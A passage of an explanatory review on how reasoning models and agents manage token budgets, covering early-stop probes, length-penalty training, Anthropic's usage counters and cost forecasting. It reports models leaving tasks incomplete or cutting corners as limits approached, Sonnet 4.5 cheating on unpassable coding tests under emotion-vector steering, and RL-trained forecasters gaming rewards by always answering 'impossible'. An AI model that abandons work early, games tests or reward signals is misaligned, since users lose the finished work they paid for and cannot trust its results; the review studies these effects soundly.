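Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide where R1-Distill-Llama-8B should have stopped on the 500 MATH test problems. With full reasoning, the model was 88.6% accurate. Stopping at the first answer that scored above 0.85 used about 24% fewer tokens and gave an accuracy of 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when stopping after a fixed number of answers and using a similar number of tokens. This difference is the best evidence that the result depends on the probe's scores and not only on shorter reasoning. But the researchers truncated finished traces,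 so they did not test a live system, where the model must produce an answer from an interrupted chain of thought.

Recognising a run that will never finish is harder. Oladri and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this on AIME problems from hidden states early in the reasoning. After 50 tokens, the AUC was 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a predictor that used only repetition, length and the uncertainty of each next token. Across nine positions in the first 300 tokens, the average advantage was 0.035, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.063). The researchers also reported the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, which pushes chance-level results above 0.5. The signal is far too weak to use for ending runs in practice. It seems much easier to tell that a model has found the right answer than to predict early on whether it will.

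### Training the model to stop

A model can also learn to end its reasoning sooner without any controller. Zeng and colleagues trained models to cut the parts of their reasoning that contribute least. Their method uses the log probability ℓₜ that the model gave to each token it wrote, adjusted for the average ℓ̄ and standard deviation σ of the response:

zₜ = (ℓₜ − ℓ̄)/σ.

The software treats the 10-token stretches with the highest total scores as the core of the reasoning and the rest as redundant. In one version of the training, if a response of T tokens exceeds a length limit L, a penalty proportional to (T − L)/T makes its redundant tokens, but not its core tokens, less likely in future. The limit decreases as training proceeds.

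The score reflects confidence, so it can only approximate usefulness. In one trace, a "Wait" at token 54 had a positive score and led the model to notice that it had misread the problem. Another "Wait" at token 1,273 had a strongly negative score, and the model used about 700 tokens to question a step it had already confirmed. But the researchers found that useful self-corrections can have low scores too. When they deleted low-scoring text from finished traces and trained a model to imitate what remained, the training failed.

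With the penalty on redundant tokens, Qwen3-8B's average response on four maths benchmarks shrank from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. A second version, which also rewards core tokens in correct responses, reached 68.3% with an average of 2,313 tokens. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from more responses finishing within the evaluation's 8,192-token cap. The original model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME, so many of its runs must have hit the cap.

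Training on maths to shorten reasoning affected accuracy differently across other benchmarks. On four of them, the first version cut the average response of Qwen3-4B from 4,401 tokens to 935 and raised average accuracy by a point. Accuracy rose from 32.8% to 49.5% on GPQA but fell from 61.7% to 50.4% on LSAT, a set of questions from the US law school admission test.

Some questions need no chain of thought. Yang and colleagues included a method that makes the model skip all reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B lost only 0.3 points and used 286 tokens instead of 2,047, but on AIME 2024 its accuracy dropped from 70.0% to 26.7%. Skipping therefore helps only if the system can identify easy questions in advance. *The Zero-Step Thinking* describes this choice as a harder form of early exit. It is plausibly harder because there is no reasoning yet to judge.

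*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) presents CARE, a method for allocating reasoning to where it helps, and compares it with ordinary GRPO training on three Qwen3 models at reasoning limits from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. CARE was usually at least as accurate as GRPO when the limit was tight, and its advantage usually shrank as the limit grew. On one contest, HMMT 2026, it stayed ahead at every limit and model size.

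### Where the knowledge sits

When a probe stops a run, the model and the controller together adjust their computation to the problem, but this doesn't show that the model knows anything about its computation. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model had finished its reasoning before the researchers chose where to cut it, so the probe could not have affected any tokens. The researchers also supplied the labelled answers from which the probe learned, the threshold and the aim of saving tokens, which turned the signal into a decision.

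A system can even manage a budget well without access to hidden states. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, built a controller that works across several separate answers to one question. After each answer, it chooses between returning the most common one, generating another, and asking the model to compare the candidates. It returns an answer once that answer has a clear lead, and turns to comparisons when new attempts stop producing new answers. Before every call, it checks that

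C + n + L ≤ B,

where C is the number of tokens spent so far, n the length of the next prompt, L the most the model may write in reply and B the budget. With 2,900 of 4,000 tokens spent, a 300-token prompt and a possible reply of 1,024 tokens would exceed the budget, so the controller doesn't make the call. A comparison with an 800-token prompt and a four-token reply would still fit.

With a budget of about 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.5% accuracy on four benchmarks with BOSS, compared with 58.6% with a method that only decides when to stop sampling. The BOSS controller tracks exactly how many tokens remain and never exceeds the budget, and Llama needs no information about the budget.

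One argument for self-knowledge is that the signal comes from the model. A linear probe cannot solve a competition problem, so if it can tell right answers from wrong ones, the model must have done most of the computation needed to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues also found a much weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, than in the reasoning model built on the same base. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, the model's production of the end-of-thinking token was a more accurate signal of when to stop than the confidence score.

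This reply is right about the source of the information, but a source need not know the information it provides. A patient's body produces the temperature that a thermometer measures, yet the patient may not know they have a fever. There would be a stronger case that the model knows if the signal affected its behaviour. Researchers could test this by steering the hidden states towards "correct" along the probe's direction and checking whether the model stops sooner than when they steer in random directions. Neither probe study reports such a test, and Oladri and colleagues acknowledge that their probe shows only that information is present.

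Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use that information. Their evidence doesn't quite show a failure, because R1's training didn't penalize length and R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to reason by imitating R1. For such a model, another check at 85% confidence can only help, and stopping at that point lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The extra checking may therefore reflect what training rewarded and be weak evidence of what the model can recognise.

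When a model is trained to stop, the network itself makes the decision, because no controller runs while it answers. This is stronger evidence of self-knowledge, although learning to write more briefly in general could eliminate many of the same tokens. Checking whether the trained model stops soon after it reaches a correct answer, however long that takes, would distinguish the two explanations.

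Passing would show only that a model can recognise something about its answer. It could stop at the right moment without estimating how many tokens it had used or had left. That is enough when the model already has the answer. When it doesn't, as with Qwen-3.6-Plus on AIME after 8,000 tokens, low confidence doesn't indicate whether the solution is 10,000 tokens away or will never come.

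## What happens when deployed models are told how much they have left?

The BOSS controller tracks the budget outside the model and never includes it in the model's input. Anthropic instead writes the remaining allowance into the context of some Claude models, using two features. Context awareness, introduced with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, gives the number of tokens left in the context window. Task budgets, introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, count down a number of tokens that the customer sets for a whole job. Some developers who use these models for long, paid work have described how the models behave as a limit approaches, though mostly without controlled experiments.

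### A usage line after each tool call

With context awareness, Anthropic's software adds text that the customer never writes. The system prompt of every request states the size of the context window, which is 200,000 tokens on the two models that now have the feature. After each tool call, the software adds a line in this form:

> Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining

The software does the subtraction, which the tags in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues left to the model.

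The line is accurate when the software adds it but goes out of date as the model writes. If Sonnet 4.5 reads the line above and then writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, 145,000 tokens remain, but the latest figure in its context is still 165,000. In a conversation without tools, the model gets the size of the window but no updates.

The line also covers only the context window, so a model with 165,000 tokens left in the window could be a few hundred tokens from its output cap.

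In October 2025, Anthropic told developers that it had trained these models to use the figure and to persist with a task to the end instead of guessing how much room was left. It compared a model without this information to a cooking show contestant without a clock. In its notes on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added that the updates help "prevent premature task abandonment", but it gave no measurements for either claim.

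### A countdown over a whole task

Anthropic released task budgets as a public beta alongside Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described them as a way for developers to control Claude's reasoning. The budget covers tool calls, tool results and the final answer as well as reasoning. The customer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens. The server then places a marker in the model's context showing the number of tokens left, and updates it as the model reads and writes.

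Anthropic's example of a security audit of a code repository shows how the countdown falls from 100,000 tokens.

| Request | New text | Tokens counted | Countdown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 tokens of tool results, then 4,000 of reasoning and another tool call | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 tokens of tool results, then a 6,000-token report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

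The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every request, so the second request carries about 7,800 tokens of input and the third about 13,000. The server counts only new text, so 81,000 tokens remain after the three requests. If it counted all the input and output each time, the requests would use about 35,800 tokens and leave about 64,200.

This difference grows quickly on longer jobs. If each of k requests adds a new tokens, the new text comes to ka tokens, but the resent history comes to roughly

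a × k(k − 1)/2.

Twenty requests that each add 5,000 tokens involve 100,000 new tokens and 950,000 resent ones. The customer pays for resent text too, though at a lower price if the server has stored it. The countdown therefore measures how much the agent has read and written rather than how much money has been spent.

A task budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic recommends also setting an output cap, which is enforced on each request. In its sample code, the task budget is 64,000 tokens and the cap is 128,000, so a model that ignored the countdown could use twice the whole task's budget in a single request.

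A customer who needs a firm limit on the total has to enforce it outside the model, as Docker's agent software and BOSS do. But a model that gets no warning can't save its results or report its progress before the limit stops it. Anthropic offers the countdown so that the model can do both in time.

There is little public evidence of how well the countdown works. A course that Anthropic offers its partner companies gives the example of a research task that dropped from 44,000 tokens to 11,000 under a budget of 25,000. A single example doesn't show how typical this is or whether the shorter research was as good. The model also used less than half of its budget, which looks more like a general push towards brevity, as with Qwen3-14B, than careful pacing.

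Anthropic suggests that customers who want to try a budget first run a sample of tasks without one and record how many tokens each one uses. They can then start with a budget at the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 out of 100 tasks stay within. Almost every task would have fitted into that budget anyway, so any change in behaviour would come from showing the model a countdown, not from a shortage of tokens.

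### Who supplies the number

The customer's software can also set the countdown itself. It needs to do so when it compacts the conversation with its own code, because the server calculates how many tokens have been used from the text it receives. Once a summary has replaced the earlier messages, the server can no longer count the tokens they used.

In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 128,000 tokens has used 45,000 before compaction. The customer's software should then send 83,000 as the remaining budget. If it doesn't, the model's countdown restarts at 128,000, which is 45,000 more than the customer intended to allow.

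Software can just as easily make the number too low by resending the full history while also lowering the remaining figure after each request. The server then subtracts the tokens in that history a second time. An agent that had used 10,000 of its 128,000 tokens would see 108,000 left instead of 118,000.

The countdown can be misleading even when it is used correctly. A new user message is supposed to start a fresh budget, but the countdown also subtracts tokens from earlier jobs that are still in the context. If the user asked for more work after the security check, with another budget of 100,000 tokens, the countdown would presumably start near 81,000.

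Models are poor at estimating the length of text they have already written, so they are unlikely to notice errors like these. A model that quotes its countdown correctly is repeating a number supplied by software, and that number is only as accurate as the customer's accounting. A researcher could therefore easily test how the number affects the model's behaviour by changing it while keeping the task and the real limits the same.

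### Which models see a figure

Anthropic's list of models with context awareness has changed. In October 2025 it included only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the stated window was 200,000, 500,000 or one million tokens, depending on the customer's access. By June 2026, Anthropic had added Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the sample usage line counted towards one million tokens. By November 2026 the list was back to the original two, and Anthropic stated that no other model receives the tags. It had also removed the sentence about training models to use the figure.

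Anthropic gives no reason for these changes. It may have removed the usage line from Sonnet 4.6, or the June list may have been a mistake. It has also deprecated Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, which would leave Haiku 4.5 as the only model there with the feature.

The table shows what Anthropic's software provided in November 2026.

| Claude models | Usage line after tool calls | Countdown if the customer sets a task budget |
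|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Not listed |
| Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | No | No |
| Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 | No | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes |
| Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | No | Yes |

Newer models therefore get a figure only if the customer asks for one, and Sonnet 5 gets neither kind of figure. Task budgets don't work in Claude Code or Cowork, Anthropic's agent products. A harness can still add its own count to the context.

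The effort levels at OpenAI and Google likewise give the model no number of tokens to track.

### Sonnet 4.5 near its limit

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the usage figure may affect a model while it works. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that plans, writes and tests software, and published the post the day Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. Cognition says Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window.

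As its context window filled, Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its progress unprompted and moved more decisively to finish its fixes. Cognition found that it also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it apparently estimated that the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The term describes a pattern of behaviour, and Cognition's post gives no evidence about whether the model feels anything.

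Instructions not to wrap up early helped only partly. Cognition found that a firm reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough, so it added another at the end.

Changing the apparent size of the window worked better. Anthropic was then offering a one-million-token window for Sonnet 4.5 as a beta feature. Cognition turned this on but capped usage at 200,000 tokens, and the model behaved normally, without the shortcuts. The cap also kept requests below the size at which Anthropic charged double for input.

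The usage line probably explains this. For customers with the beta feature, the stated window was one million tokens. With 180,000 tokens in the context, the line would have shown 820,000 remaining instead of 20,000, even though Cognition's cap still left the agent only 20,000.

Models also become less accurate as their context fills, but that can't easily explain the difference, because the context could be equally full in both set-ups while the token allowance shown to the model differed. The million-token service may have differed from the standard one in other ways, but the result suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was reacting more to its stated allowance than to the amount of text it had to process.

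Cognition also observed that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. This is harder to explain, because the usage line should have given it the right number after every tool call. An outdated line would have made it overestimate, since the number of tokens left only falls as the model writes.

Devin may have run some tools in a way that didn't trigger the updates, so the model had to estimate without them. Or the model may have subtracted tokens for work it predicted it would still do. Cognition gives no examples of the estimates, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Their precision is weak evidence of a real count, since a model can write "83,412" as easily as "about 80,000".

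Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes to files without being told to, and did so more often as it neared the end of its context window. It tended to write longer summaries when the window was shorter, and sometimes spent more tokens on them than on solving the problem. The notes left out important details, and performance fell when Cognition relied on them in place of its own summarising system.

The model also ran many tool calls in parallel early in the window and became more cautious near the limit. Cognition infers that training had taught it how many tokens its tool calls would produce. The model would then have to estimate roughly how many tokens a call would produce, as well as track how many it had left. But the same pattern would appear if the model simply did less at once when the usage figure was high.

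This is a developer's field report, not a controlled study. Cognition was rebuilding Devin around the new model at the same time. It reports overall scores, such as an 18% gain in planning performance, but not how often the model stopped early with either window.

Cognition's account seems to contradict Anthropic's claim that usage updates prevent models from abandoning tasks early, but both could be right. The updates might keep a model working when it has plenty of tokens left and would otherwise underestimate how many, but also make it rush as the count falls. Running the same tasks with and without the updates would show which effect is larger.

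### What changed with Opus 4.5

Anthropic reports the same behaviour in its account of building a harness for coding jobs that last several hours. The models wrapped up early as they approached their own estimate of their limit. In Sonnet 4.5 the tendency was so strong that compaction alone didn't solve it.

The engineers used context resets instead. In a reset, the harness clears the context window and starts a new agent with a written handoff that describes the state of the work and the next steps. Resets add complexity, tokens and delay, and the handoff has to contain everything the new agent needs.

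Compaction frees space, and the next usage line should show more room, so it isn't obvious why compaction should fail. Anthropic's explanation is that it doesn't give the agent a clean slate. One guess is that the summary carries over earlier remarks about running out of space, which would keep the model rushing after the shortage had passed.

Anthropic's account of the harness reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, stating that the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Neither account gives counts.

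Better training could explain the improvement, but so could the lack of a usage line. Opus 4.5 isn't among the models with context awareness in Anthropic's lists from June or November 2026. If it also had no usage line during these tests, switching from Sonnet 4.5 changed both the model and the information it received. The rushing may have stopped because the model no longer saw a shrinking number. Testing Opus 4.5 with the usage line, or Sonnet 4.5 without it, would distinguish the two explanations.

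Models can also complain about token limits without any countdown. Igbinedion and colleagues used the term "context anxiety" for such complaints on the Tower of Hanoi. These complaints are judgements about the size of a task, whereas Cognition and Anthropic describe a model that rushes as its context window fills. A model could show either behaviour without the other, so evidence of one does not replicate findings about the other.

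### A "desperate" signal at 501,000 tokens

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5 and came across one case that involved a token budget. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They then averaged the hidden states over the stories for one emotion e and subtracted the average across emotions:

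vₑ = h̄ₑ − h̄.

After removing patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, the researchers had a direction for each emotion in the space of hidden states. They call an emotion vector active when the model's hidden state points along its direction, and they stress that this does not imply the model has any subjective experience.

The researchers measured these vectors on transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios and looked through the 50 transcripts where each vector was most active. One example they chose comes from an internal Claude Code session. The "desperate" vector became active when the model wrote in its reasoning, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." The "happy" vector, which had been active where the model noted that the user wanted to continue, declined. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model seems to associate token limits with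 negative reactions.

Some retellings claim more than the paper does. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), captions the example as the model "running low on tokens". The paper says only that the model had used a substantial portion of its budget, and the snippet doesn't give the total. The session had used 501,000 tokens, more than twice Sonnet 4.5's standard window, so it either had the million-token window, with about half still free, or counted tokens across several windows.

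The example shows only that the "desperate" vector was active as the model reasoned that it needed to be efficient. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, writes that the model was "prompted" to reason this way, which a reader could take to mean that the vector caused the reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the "desperate" vector responded to the shortage of tokens or to the language around it. The researchers ran a test that could settle this for another emotion, fear. They gave the model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the dose, and the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous. A similar test here would change only the number of tokens used, keeping the total budget and the rest of the sentence fixed. If the "desperate" vector were equally active with 50,000 tokens used, it would be responding to talk of efficiency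 and not to how many tokens were left.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It tests how much of the evidence for emotion concepts comes from vocabulary alone, using static word vectors, which assign each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify emotions in text, even after passages that named those emotions were removed. For example, in one of Anthropic's sample stories, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. The story never calls him desperate, but it contains many words that often appear near "desperate" in other texts.

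Since the original stories weren't available, the paper tested Anthropic's procedure on other material and did not test the vectors in Claude. Its criticism applies to reading emotions from hidden states, but not to experiments that change those states. The token-budget example involves only reading hidden states, so the criticism fully applies to it.

Sofroniew and colleagues have stronger evidence that the "desperate" vector can change behaviour in other situations. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to write code to pass tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers steered strongly against the vector and in about 70% when they steered equally strongly towards it. In some runs with more cheating, the model's reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

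Together with Cognition's report, this suggests a possible mechanism for the shortcuts. A shrinking token budget might activate the "desperate" vector, which might then make the model more likely to cut corners. But the only evidence that a shrinking budget activates the vector is a single example, chosen from transcripts where the vector was most active. The link between the vector and cutting corners was found using impossible tests, not a shortage of tokens.

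The vectors also mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently producing. The researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state, so the example doesn't show anxiety building over a session. To test the proposed mechanism, they could suppress the "desperate" vector as Sonnet 4.5's window fills and count how often the model leaves its work unfinished.

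## Can agents forecast what a task will still cost?

A countdown shows an agent how many tokens it has left, but to tell whether it can finish, the agent also needs to estimate how many more the task will take. For a single answer, that number depends on the question and on how the model tends to write. For an agent's task, it also depends on what the agent finds as it works. A programming agent may open an unexpectedly long file, follow the wrong explanation of a bug, or finish a repair and see the tests fail.

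Retries alone can make a task's token use hard to predict. Suppose each attempt at a repair takes 10,000 tokens and works half the time. The average total is 20,000 tokens, but one job in eight needs at least four attempts, and so at least 40,000 tokens. An agent that doesn't account for retries will predict 10,000 tokens. That is the most likely total, but it is also the minimum, so the forecast is too low half the time and never too high.

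### Forecasts before the work starts

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the token use of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. Each model attempted each problem four times. The longest of the four runs, measured in tokens, was typically about twice the length of the shortest, and the largest differences were about 30-fold. Much of a single run's token use would therefore be unpredictable even to someone who understood the problem perfectly.

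Human judgements of difficulty only roughly predicted token use. Of the problems that experts expected to take over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

The researchers then asked the agents to forecast their own token use. An agent could inspect the code and run commands, but it had to return an estimate instead of fixing the code. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in actual use. All eight models tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual use reached millions of tokens.

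Input is probably harder to forecast because the harness resends the conversation on every round, and Bai and colleagues count the resent text each time. If an agent expects 20 equal rounds but needs 30, the new text is 50% longer than expected and the resent text is more than twice as long.

Forecasting a task's cost can itself be expensive. Sonnet 4.5's forecast cost about a third as much as the task, and GPT-5.2's cost less than 6% as much. For two older Claude models, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task, so running the task and measuring its cost would have been cheaper.

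An outside predictor may be enough for budgeting. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a lightweight way to predict what a new coding task will cost, and finds that specifying some tasks more carefully can substantially reduce token use. As with the probes, an agent's forecast would be evidence of self-knowledge only if it were more accurate than such predictors.

### Asking again at every turn

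A forecast should become easier as the work progresses and the agent learns what the task involves. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this by asking for a new forecast after every turn:

1. The agent attempts a task with no budget enforced, while software records its actions, token use and final result.
2. For every turn except the last, the software shows the same model the record up to that point, the tokens used on each turn and the total budget.
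3. The model gives a lower and an upper bound on the tokens it still needs, or answers "impossible" if it expects not to finish within the budget.
4. The researchers compare this answer with what happened in the rest of the recorded run.

The forecasts are made outside the original run, so the tokens they use do not change the number being forecast. *BAGEN* calls this number "remaining budget", but it is how many more tokens the run will use. It differs from the remaining allowance, which the model can calculate by subtracting the tokens already used from the total allowed.

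The test covered four environments:

| Environment | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes to their targets on a grid, where a wrong push may be irreversible | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fix problems in real software | A token budget set for each model, with at most 160 turns |
| Warehouse | Manage a distributor's orders, stock and borrowing for about five months | Money, time and storage space |

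The Warehouse environment uses real sales data from an electronics distributor. Its budgets cover resources the agent commits in the simulated business, so only the other three environments test forecasts of token use.

An interval scores well if it is narrow and contains the true cost. If the true cost to go is R and the model forecasts a range from L to H, the score is

S = max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

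If the true token count is 1,000, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scores 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6, and a narrower forecast of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A forecast of 700 to 950 scores zero, even though it misses by only 50 tokens. The score covers only successful runs, and answering "impossible" on one of them also scores zero.

Random variation in token use limits this score even for an ideal forecaster. Suppose the true token count is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000, similar to the twofold spread in the coding runs. The best interval to predict is then about 1,280 to 2,000 tokens, and its average score is only 0.4.

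The next table shows how often each model's interval contained the true value on successful runs, with its task success rate in brackets. Warehouse has no success rate because its goal is to make as much money as possible.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% (71.9%) | 23.1% (75.8%) | 46.4% (56.2%) | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% (68.8%) | 36.5% (71.1%) | 45.1% (51.6%) | 17.3% |
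| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% (68.8%) | 20.7% (53.9%) | 8.8% (39.1%) | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% (57.8%) | 21.4% (68.0%) | 36.0% (35.2%) | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% (33.3%) | 0.0% (35.2%) | 10.8% (7.0%) | 17.3% |

Almost every model's forecasts were wrong more often than right in every environment. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts were too low more often than too high. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones.

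The models ran with little or no reasoning and could write at most 800 tokens per response. They might forecast better with more room to reason, and newer models might also do better.

Forecasts did not always improve as the runs progressed. Lin and colleagues used a macro-F1 score to measure how well models separated tasks they would finish from those they would not, giving both groups equal weight. On Sokoban, Gemini scored 40.0% on first-turn forecasts and 61.9% across all turns. On SWE-bench, Qwen's score fell from 47.6% to 35.1%. In Warehouse, where the researchers made half the cases achievable, both Claude models scored 33.3% on the first turn, the same score a model would get by giving one answer every time.

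The paper describes its headline correlation, r ≈ 0.35, in three different ways. In the introduction it is between task success and interval accuracy, in a later passage between task success and feasibility prediction, and in another between interval accuracy and feasibility prediction. In the published results for the 15 combinations with a success rate, the correlation is about 0.44 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out either no relationship or a strong one. Individual cases are better evidence that forecasting is a separate skill from doing the task. For example, GPT-5.2 had the most accurate intervals on SWE-bench but only the fourth-highest success rate.

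### Giving up on a hopeless task

Stopping early within one answer usually makes sense because the model already has the answer, but an agent may also need to stop because it will never solve the task. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi K2. In the most expensive runs, agents also repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often, which a harness could detect without a forecast from the model.

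The models in *BAGEN* were late to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Some of this delay is unavoidable. Opus solved 71.9% of its SWE-bench tasks, so until a run shows signs of trouble, the best prediction is that it will succeed, even if it later fails. A run may also fail because of a late mistake that nobody could have foreseen. To separate bad forecasts from bad luck, researchers could continue the same partial run several times and measure how often it succeeds.

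Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the software had ended each run at the first answer of "impossible". This would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied greatly between environments:

| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
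| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 90.9% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 27.9% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% | 41.9% | 28.2% |

The Warehouse environment raises the total token savings considerably. The researchers chose its targets and budgets after the runs so that half of the runs would fail, and some of those targets may have been obviously out of reach. GPT-5.2 saved the most overall, but it saved less than a third of the tokens in each of the other environments.

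The risk of stopping a run that would have succeeded may also be higher than the reported rates suggest. The paper reports that 2.2 to 6.6% of forecasts on successful runs were wrongly "impossible", but these rates seem to include forecasts from failed runs, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are. The count for Qwen on Sokoban includes 1,038 forecasts, far too many to come from the roughly nine runs that succeeded.

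Whether to stop a task early depends on what a success is worth. Suppose 100 tasks cost $1 each and 40 of them fail. If stopping early halves the tokens spent on failures but also stops three tasks that would have succeeded, it saves about $20, which is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about $6.70. The saving would be smaller in a live system, which also has to pay for the forecasts. The calculation from recorded runs leaves out that cost.

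### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast its remaining cost in a simpler version of Sokoban. They first fine-tuned it on 794 partial runs labeled with the correct answers, then used reinforcement learning. A correct forecast of "impossible" earned 0.2 points. An interval that contained the true cost earned up to 1.8 points, with more for narrower intervals, and one that missed it earned nothing.

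Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at predicting whether it would finish from 25.5% to about 90%. The researchers conclude that the model already had this ability and only needed to learn how to express it. The low initial score partly supports this. Half the test cases were impossible, so giving the same valid answer every time would have scored 50%, and the model must often have given answers in neither accepted form before fine-tuning. But the model could also have reached 90% by learning a simple rule from the examples, such as predicting failure once a run has used more tokens than most successful ones.

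Forecasting the amount was harder. The untrained model's intervals contained the true cost in 10.5% of the cases it could finish. With fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the best combination of coverage and precision was intervals that contained the true cost in 47% of cases, with midpoints typically off by 28%. Coverage was higher, at about 90% or more, for models trained to give intervals extending 1,000 tokens either side of their estimate, but their midpoints were typically off by about 170%. Such a wide range is of little use when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens.

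Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage failed. Some models answered "impossible" every time, which earned a small but reliable reward, and another gave single numbers instead of intervals.

The models' training transferred poorly to other tasks. In three tests between Sokoban and Search-R1, trained models kept 17 to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task. Even these figures overstate how well cost forecasting transferred. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on Search-R1, its intervals contained the true cost in 56.7% of cases on that task but in none on Sokoban, so under the training reward, everything it earned on Sokoban must have come from correct answers of "impossible". A Llama model trained on Sokoban also produced no accurate intervals on Search-R1, but it had produced none on Sokoban either, so it had little forecasting skill to transfer.

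The model may therefore have learned how many tokens tasks in one environment usually use. That would help with another Sokoban puzzle, but not with a search whose token use depends on different events.

### Quitting with budget to spare

Search agents can also leave much of their budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a budget of tool calls instead of tokens. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages. It averaged only 14.2 searches and 1.4 page visits, and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. Raising the budget from 30 to 100 barely increased its use of either tool. The agents stopped when they accepted an answer or treated the search as stuck, although they had plenty of calls left.

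The researchers added a Budget Tracker, which reports the calls used and remaining after each tool response, and accuracy rose to 14.6%. The tracker also helped two other models on BrowseComp and all three models on two further benchmarks, though several gains were small compared with the variation between runs. With a budget of ten calls per tool, Gemini with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as Gemini without it on a budget of 100. The average cost fell from 9.9 to 6.8 cents per question.

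The improvement may not come from the count alone, because the tracker also includes instructions to make the best use of resources and advice on how to behave when the budget is high or low. A comparison using the same advice with a false count would show how much the count matters.

A larger system called BATS adds planning and checking. When the agent proposes an answer, the system compares it with each condition in the question. It can accept the answer, continue on the same path, or abandon that path if the evidence contradicts it or too little budget remains. BATS raised Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp to 24.6%. Part of this gain came from using more of the budget, since accuracy was 18.7% when the system stopped at its first verified answer.

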